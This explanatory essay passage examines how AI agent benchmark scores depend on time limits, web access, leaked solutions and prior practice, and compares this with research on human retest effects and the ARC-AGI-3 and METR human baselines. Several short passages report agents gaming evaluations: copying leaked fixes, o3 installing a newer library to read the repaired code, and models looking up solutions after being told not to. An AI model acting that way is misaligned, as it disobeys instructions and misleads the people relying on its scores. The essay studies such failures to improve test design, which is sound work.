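OB-1's first case raised a question about Terminal-Bench's time and resource limits, separate from leaks. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that official entries for version 2.0 may not change a task's limits on time, processors, memory or storage. The organisers defend fixed limits by comparing an agent to a student, who may do better in an exam with more time. But the task writers based the limits on their own experience of using computing resources, without a particular user's deadline in mind.

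*Benchmarks as Software*, a case study by Buchanan, Linderman and Re for the 2026 ICML conference, examined how much these limits affect comparisons between harnesses. The researchers ran OpenAI models with Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and with Terminus-2, Terminal-Bench's standard harness. Switching from Codex to Terminus-2 lowered accuracy by up to 29.9 points. The gap closed when the models had more time, and the researchers concluded that Terminus-2 had made them slower rather than less capable.

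The longer version of the study, by Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), supports a slightly weaker conclusion. The researchers multiplied the time limits by 32, so a ten-minute limit would become more than five hours. This closed a gap of about 20 points for GPT-5.4, but only narrowed the smaller GPT-5.4 mini's gap from about 30 points to 5. Some of the smaller model's difficulty with Terminus-2 may therefore have had another cause. Extra time, like extra turns, also gives an agent more chances to recover from its mistakes.

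Under the normal limits, more than half of the failed runs ended because time ran out. The share was 68% with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and 18% with Google's Gemini CLI. A failure at the time limit is weak evidence that an agent can't do a task. Failures under the extended limits are stronger evidence because few runs of the larger models still ran out of time. Those models must have failed the remaining tasks for some other reason.

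The better time limit depends on the use. Someone waiting at the keyboard for a repair has good reason to prefer an agent that finishes in five minutes, so the score under a short limit is more relevant to them. A long limit is more relevant to overnight jobs and to estimates of the most an attacker could achieve. The organisers were right to reject OB-1's first score because the other entries had less time, but a 30-minute limit would have been just as valid if it had applied to everyone.

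Buchanan and colleagues recommend that testers treat the time budget as part of the measurement and check how sensitive the results are to it. They also suggest setting the budget so that a known correct solution finishes with at least 50% to spare, to keep agents from failing merely because a machine was slow. They applied this margin to tasks whose budgets had been too tight in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a revision that repaired 28 of the 89 tasks.

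### When looking things up is part of the skill

Programmers routinely search the web and read old commits, and doctors consult reference works. One might therefore object that an agent without these sources works under conditions no professional would accept, and that a low score in a sealed environment would be as misleading as a high score helped by leaked answers. Jain partly agrees, because some tests are meant to measure how well an agent uses everything around a real project, and those tests should allow wide access.

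The objection is convincing for sources that would also be available in the situation the score is meant to predict. A programmer repairing a new bug can read the documentation, earlier commits and discussions of similar problems, but not the fix, which doesn't exist yet. An agent that combines several documents to solve a new problem is using a skill it can use again, while copying a finished fix mainly shows that the agent can find one.

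In some jobs, though, finding an existing fix is what the user wants. A company that runs an old version of a program may have bugs that the developers have already fixed in a newer one, and a sensible programmer would check for that before writing anything. Suppose that 20 of a company's 100 bugs have public fixes, and that its bugs are about as hard as those in SWE-Bench Pro. Going by Cursor's figures, Opus 4.8 should fix about 87% of those 20 and 73% of the other 80, or about 76 in total. The standard score of 87% would be right only if all 100 bugs had public fixes.

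Even the sealed score is an imperfect measure of how well the model would fix new bugs. The 73% could be too low because Cursor's seal blocked online documentation along with the fixes, or too high because the model may have remembered some fixes from training. A better test would let the agent use the web as it was on the day somebody reported the bug. Han and colleagues tried something like this with their date filter, but it relied on page dates that were sometimes missing.

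Questions about science and medicine need a similar distinction. Han and colleagues argue that tests like HLE were built to measure knowledge and reasoning, and that developers of search agents should rely more on search tests such as BrowseComp, whose answers are hard to find. An agent that finds such an answer on an ordinary page has done the search that the test is meant to measure, while an agent that finds a copy of the test with its answers has avoided it.

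Search tests have the opposite problem when the agent already knows the answer. The Decoder describes a study in which agents solved many BrowseComp questions in a few steps, apparently by recalling an answer and then looking for a page to confirm it. They needed far more search rounds on LiveBrowseComp, which uses recent information. A high BrowseComp score may therefore depend a good deal on prior exposure, although the test is meant to measure research.

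Written guides are harder to classify. Monk Z thinks OB-1's eight guides would have been defensible if OpenBlock had declared them, since many good agents come with reference material. Declaring them would have let readers judge the score properly, but it wouldn't have made the tasks newer to the agent. A general manual for a programming language helps with tasks nobody anticipated, whereas a guide that someone wrote after studying the test's tasks is preparation for that test, like a harness made for ARC-AGI-3.

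### What a usable rule has to specify

The rule "internet access allowed" is too vague for readers to interpret a score, and "no cheating" is hard to enforce. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study of hacking tasks, found that telling models not to look up solutions made them do it less but didn't stop them. When the answer is public, testers need to block the source or at least check what the agent read.

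For a test based on old bugs, a usable rule might read as follows:

- **Sources:** The agent may read the project's history up to the date of the bug report and a saved copy of the documentation from that date. It may download listed software packages, in versions from before the fix. The testers block everything else.
- **Time:** Every agent gets 30 minutes per task on the same type of machine. The testers also report scores at two hours.
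- **Tools:** The agent may use a command line and a text editor. Submitters list every file, guide and stored memory that comes with the agent, and none of them may contain solutions or tests from the benchmark.
- **Transcripts:** Submitters provide the full record of every run, including failures, and the testers publish the records with the judge's findings. If an agent reaches a solution anyway, the testers close the leak and repeat the run.

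Limiting package versions matters because a newer version may contain the fix. CAISI found that o3 had installed the latest release of a library and read the repaired code. Records of failed runs show whether an agent ran out of time, lacked a tool or misunderstood the task. Repeating a run takes more work than scoring it zero, but it produces an estimate of what the agent can do without the answer.

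Publishing the transcripts also has a drawback, because they contain working solutions that later agents can find online and developers can add to training data. Han and colleagues warn that open search logs can spread test questions beyond their original source. Testers could show the transcripts to independent reviewers and publish them only after retiring the tasks, but outsiders would have to trust the reviewers until then.

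## Comparing machines with people who have or have not practised

Testers often compare an AI system's score with human scores, which also depend on prior exposure. Psychologists have studied this effect for about a century, partly because many people take ability tests more than once. Hausknecht, Halpert and colleagues note in *Retesting in selection* (2007) that as many as 25% to 50% of applicants for jobs and courses do so.

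### How much people gain from practice

Hausknecht and colleagues combined 50 studies with 134,436 participants and found that retaking a test raised scores by 0.26 standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. For IQ scores it is 15 points, so the gain is about 4 points. An average applicant who gained that much would score above 60% of first-time test takers.

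The gains from retaking a test stop after a few attempts. *Retest effects in cognitive ability tests* (Scharfen, Peters and Holling, 2018) analysed 122 studies with 153,185 participants and found no further improvement after the third test. *Retest effects in working memory capacity tests* (Scharfen, Jansen and Holling, 2018) found that scores kept rising until the fourth test when people had to hold information in mind while using it.

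Both Hausknecht's analysis and the larger one by Scharfen, Peters and Holling found that the gain depends on whether the second test repeats the first. Sommer and Arendasy (2025), in *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation*, bring together average effects from several such analyses, along with the effects of deliberate preparation:

| Experience before the scored test | Effect size | In IQ points |
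|---|---|---|
| Learning the test's format | negligible | about 0 |
| Taking an alternate form | 0.22–0.23 | 3.3–3.5 |
| Taking the identical test | 0.37–0.42 | 5.6–6.3 |
| Practising on sample items | 0.22–0.40 | 3.3–6.0 |
| Coaching by an instructor | 0.33–0.64 | 5.0–9.6 |

When people retake an identical test, more than half of their gain also appears on an alternate form, so most of it can't come from remembering particular answers. If the alternate items differ from the originals only on the surface, people often gain almost as much as they do on the identical test. A hidden set of ARC puzzles has the same weakness when developers can generate puzzles with closely related rules.

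People and language models differ most in the first row. Adults already know how to pick an answer from a list, so explaining the format hardly changes their scores. But practice with the format greatly helped some of the older language models that Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues tested. Giving a model practice items that people didn't get may therefore make a comparison fairer, at least if the practice teaches only the format.

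Some universities and companies now apply a version of train-before-test to people by offering free practice material, so that applicants who can't pay for coaching aren't at a disadvantage. Testers can also reduce practice during the test itself by using an adaptive test, which picks each item according to a person's earlier answers, usually so that the person has about an even chance of solving it. Sommer and Arendasy explain that items this hard leave people little spare attention for working out better strategies, and that people who first take an adaptive test gain less on a retest. An adaptive test can't undo the practice people did at home on sample items.

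### Whether a practised score measures the same thing

A person whose score rises may have become more able in general or only better at the test. People who do well on one mental test, such as vocabulary, tend to do well on others, such as mentally rotating shapes. Psychologists summarise this overlap as general ability, or g, and call a test "g-loaded" if its scores correlate strongly with g.

*Score gains on g-loaded tests* (te Nijenhuis, van Vianen and van der Flier, 2007) combined 64 retest studies with 26,990 participants. People gained less from retaking tests that were more g-loaded, meaning more strongly correlated with general mental ability. After statistical corrections, the correlation between g-loading and score gain was −1.00, the lowest possible value, and the researchers concluded that the gains did not reflect general ability.

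Their method can't quite show that, because a correlation describes only the pattern of gains across tests. Suppose a vocabulary test is twice as g-loaded as a number-copying test. A real rise in general ability adds 2 points to vocabulary and 1 to copying, while practice adds 1 point to vocabulary and 5 to copying. Vocabulary gains 3 points in total and copying gains 6, so the less g-loaded test gains more even though general ability rose. The finding is still good evidence that general ability isn't the main source of the gains, and an hour or two of testing is unlikely to raise general ability.

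Lievens, Reeve and Heggestad (2007), in *An examination of psychometric bias due to retesting on cognitive ability tests*, asked whether a retest score measures the same thing as a first score. Among 941 candidates taking a high-stakes test, retest scores reflected general ability less and memory more than first scores did. Unlike first scores, they also did not predict the later performance the test was meant to predict.

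Sommer and Arendasy are less pessimistic, citing several studies in which retesting and coaching left the relationship between a test and general ability unchanged. In their account, people learn which strategies suit the items, which improves a narrow skill. They agree with Lievens and colleagues that gains don't spread to general ability, but disagree about whether practised scores still rank people properly. Whether they do may depend on how evenly people gain. If practice adds four points to everyone's score, the order stays the same, but if only some candidates memorise items, the order partly reflects who memorised.

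Lievens, Buyse and Sackett (2005), in *Retest Effects in Operational Selection Settings*, compared people who had reached the same score with different amounts of practice. Those who passed on their first attempt later did better academically than those who got the same score on their second. Practice may have inflated the second group's scores, but their earlier failure is also evidence about their ability. If a candidate scores 60 and then 70, the best estimate of their ability is probably somewhat below 70, even if they learned nothing in between.

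In the same study, though, second scores on a test of knowledge predicted performance better than first scores did. Candidates may have learned more about the subject between the tests, and that knowledge would have been useful afterwards.

### Tests that teach

Dynamic testing measures learning during the test, which is considered a nuisance in most tests. As *Differential Effects of Social and Digital Feedback Interventions* explains, an ordinary reasoning test presents its items in a fixed order without feedback, while a dynamic test adds opportunities to learn, so that testers can estimate a person's learning ability as well as their current level. In *Gifted and Average-Ability Children's Potential for Solving Analogy Items*, for example, children solved some analogies, received training with graduated hints, and then solved more. The researchers looked at how much the children improved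 and how much instruction they needed.

Dynamic assessment should be most useful when people's past opportunities differ. A child who has just started learning to read, or who speaks another language at home, may score close to zero on an ordinary reading test whatever their potential. In *Dynamic assessment as a predictor of reading development*, Dixon, Oxley and colleagues (2023) reviewed studies that followed children over time. Dynamic tests typically accounted for an extra 1% to 9% of the differences in later reading fluency, beyond what ordinary tests could predict. For reading comprehension, tests of how well children learn how words are built from parts accounted for 4% to 33.4%. But they found no study that directly examined whether dynamic tests were valid for children from different linguistic and cultural backgrounds, who are one of the main reasons for using them.

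Dynamic tests are also hard to standardise, because one teacher may give better hints than another. *When, How, and If Intelligence Testing Matters for Academic Achievement* finds some evidence that the results predict how students will do, but less evidence that using them benefits anyone. In the study of analogies, trained children improved more than untrained ones, but they had also seen more analogies, so their improvement may partly reflect exposure rather than learning potential.

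Scoring the improvement has further problems. A child who goes from 5 to 12 out of 20 gains 7 points, but one who starts at 15 can gain at most 5, however quickly they learn. Improvement is also a noisier measure than either score. If chance typically moves each score by 2 points, it moves the difference between them by √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points.

ARC-AGI-3 somewhat resembles dynamic testing, since it counts the moves a player needs to learn an unfamiliar game, including the wasted ones. It has no teacher, which avoids the problem of uneven teaching. To turn the move count into a score, the testers first had to find out how many moves people need.

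### The people who played ARC-AGI-3

ARC Prize couldn't use the records of people who had played the ARC-AGI-3 preview games online, because some might have played anonymously before logging in. It therefore planned a controlled study in which everyone would play each game for the first time.

The ARC Prize Foundation tested about 500 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco (its published counts are 486 and 458) and aimed for ten players per game. Each session lasted 90 minutes, and people tried about nine games. They received $115 to $140 for taking part and another $5 for each game they finished. They could restart the level they were on but had only one attempt at each game. ARC Prize says they had no scratch pad or code interpreter.

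The foundation kept a game only if at least two people completed every level, and sent the others back to their developers for revision. Its statement that people can solve 100% of the games is based on this rule and is true of people as a group, but individual players fail quite often. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 plays of the 25 public games, of which only 145 (42%) ended with every level complete. All ten people who played one game finished it, while only 2 of 14 finished another.

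ARC-AGI-1 has a similar gap between what at least one person can solve and what a typical person can. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and colleagues, 2025) reports answers from more than 1,700 people recruited online. For 790 of the 800 public tasks, at least one participant found the solution within three attempts, but the average participant solved only 76.2% of the training tasks and 64.2% of the harder evaluation tasks. A system that scored 80% on the evaluation tasks would do much better than the average participant but much worse than all the participants combined.

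Requiring two successes out of ten doesn't guarantee that a game is easy for people, either. If each player has a 10% chance of finishing, the chance that at least two of ten will do so is:

1 − 0.9¹⁰ − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 26%

About a quarter of such difficult games would pass on the first try, and revised games can be tested again. The rule also removes games that people can't manage, but not games that machines can't manage, so the resulting collection will favour people to some extent.

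The way the foundation counts moves favours the human players further. The human baseline for each level is the median number of moves among only the people who completed it. In the game g50t, 3 of 14 players completed the last level, so its baseline is the second-best of those three. If all 14 were counted, the median player would have failed the level. Later levels carry more weight in the score and tend to have the most selective baselines, because weaker players have already dropped out.

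The "100%" for people, which is contrasted with under 1% for AI, is a matter of definition and should not be read as the score of an average person. The forum user momom2 is right about this, but too harsh in calling the contrast "basically p-hacking", meaning that the testers chose their measures to produce an impressive result. The foundation published its rules and the number of people who failed each public game. ARC Prize also sensibly takes a median to represent proficient play without letting one lucky run set the standard. At first it used the second-best player, which was stricter still.

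When models were failing, these choices exaggerated the human lead. They make the later claim of human parity for GPT-6 Astra an understatement. With the Provider Adapter, the model beat the baseline on 96% of levels, and that baseline leaves out everyone who failed, so the model was probably ahead of well over half the people tested. The result doesn't show that the model learns faster than the best human players, or that it could solve the games that the foundation dropped because people found them too hard.

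Effort may explain part of the human failure rate. Unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of 5.9 minutes, although nobody asked players to stop until 20 minutes had passed. Many people evidently gave up early, which could make sense when a finished game paid $5 and the next one might be easier. The foundation excluded players who rushed through games with little engagement, but others may have tried only moderately hard. In Firestone's terms, such failures are poor evidence about competence. Measuring what people can do would require paying them more to persist.

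### Background experience in Omniglot and METR's timings

Two test-takers who are both new to a task may still be unequally prepared for it if their backgrounds differ. Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, is a well-documented example. Brenden Lake and colleagues designed it to test how well people and machines learn from a single example. The test-taker sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and must pick out another drawing of it from 20 characters in the same alphabet. In 2015, people chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, while the researchers' program, which represented characters as sequences of pen strokes, chose wrongly 3.3% of the time.

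The program had first studied 30 other alphabets, which is more than most people ever see, so the researchers also proposed a harder condition with only five. Many later researchers instead made the task easier. They mixed the alphabets, so a neural network could practise on some characters from an alphabet and be tested on others from the same one. They also added rotated copies of the practice characters, and drew the 20 choices from different alphabets, which makes them easier to tell apart. Error rates fell to a few per cent, and machines seemed to perform as well as people.

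In a 2019 progress report, Lake and colleagues returned to the original conditions. One popular type of network was wrong about 14% of the time after studying 30 alphabets and about 30% of the time after studying five. With the same reduction, their own program's error rate rose only from 3.3% to 4.2%. Both systems learned each test character from one example, so "one-shot learning" was an accurate description, but it left out the earlier training that affected the error rates. Even five alphabets may not match a person's background, since people have also spent years drawing and looking at other things.

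METR rates AI agents by the length of the tasks they can complete in half of their attempts. It measures length by how long the tasks take people, so it had to decide how much background those people should have. For a small set of problems in its own software, it timed both the programmers who maintained the code and skilled contractors who had never worked on it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long.

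If a maintainer fixes a bug in 20 minutes, a contractor might need from 100 minutes to 6 hours. An agent that fixes half of all such bugs could therefore be described as handling 20-minute tasks or 6-hour tasks, depending on whose time is used. METR found that the agents' results fitted the contractors' times better, and suggested that its ratings describe the work of people with little background in a project.

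Contractors are the natural comparison for a claim about unfamiliar code. A company deciding whether to give its maintainers' work to an agent should care more about how long the maintainers take. But even for a claim about unfamiliar code, contractors may be the wrong comparison on a famous public project such as Django, because the model has probably read the project's code many times in training.

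### What testers can match, and what they can't

Testers can control test conditions fairly well. They can give people and models the same instructions, the same number of practice items and attempts, and equivalent ways of keeping notes, and they can count failures in the same way for both. If a model's score is the best of several runs, the human score should be too, and if a model may write code, people who can program should be allowed to do so. Equal time is harder to define, since a model can produce pages of reasoning in the time a person takes to read the question. Testers may have to choose time limits that suit the use they have in mind.

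Testers can also control recent practice. They can recruit people who have never seen a kind of puzzle, or train them for a set number of hours, and Omniglot's background sets allow similar control over what machines practise on. If a company has trained a model on thousands of similar puzzles and the claim is about whether the model or people learn better, it should compare the model with people who have also practised such puzzles. The human studies suggest that these people would score higher than beginners, though a gain of a few IQ points on a retest doesn't show what effect months of practice would have.

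People and models don't have the same kind of lifetime experience. Someone who read at 250 words a minute for 16 hours a day over 30 years would get through about 2.6 billion words. A model trained on 2 trillion tokens has processed several hundred times as much text. But the person has also spent those years seeing, moving and handling objects, and there is no way to say how many pages of text an hour of that is worth. People also inherit some of their abilities through evolution, which Chollet would count among their priors. Testers can't remove experience either, since an adult can't forget how objects move, and a language model without its pretraining would no longer be the system the testers wanted to assess.

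Test designers can try to reduce the effect of prior practice, as the designers of ARC-AGI-3 did by requiring only Core Knowledge. But most adults have probably played some video games, and may expect a key to move something, a level to have a goal and each new level to build on the last. Testers could ask players how much they have played video games and check whether regular players need fewer moves. If they do, the human baseline partly reflects practice, and testers could report separate baselines for people with and without it.
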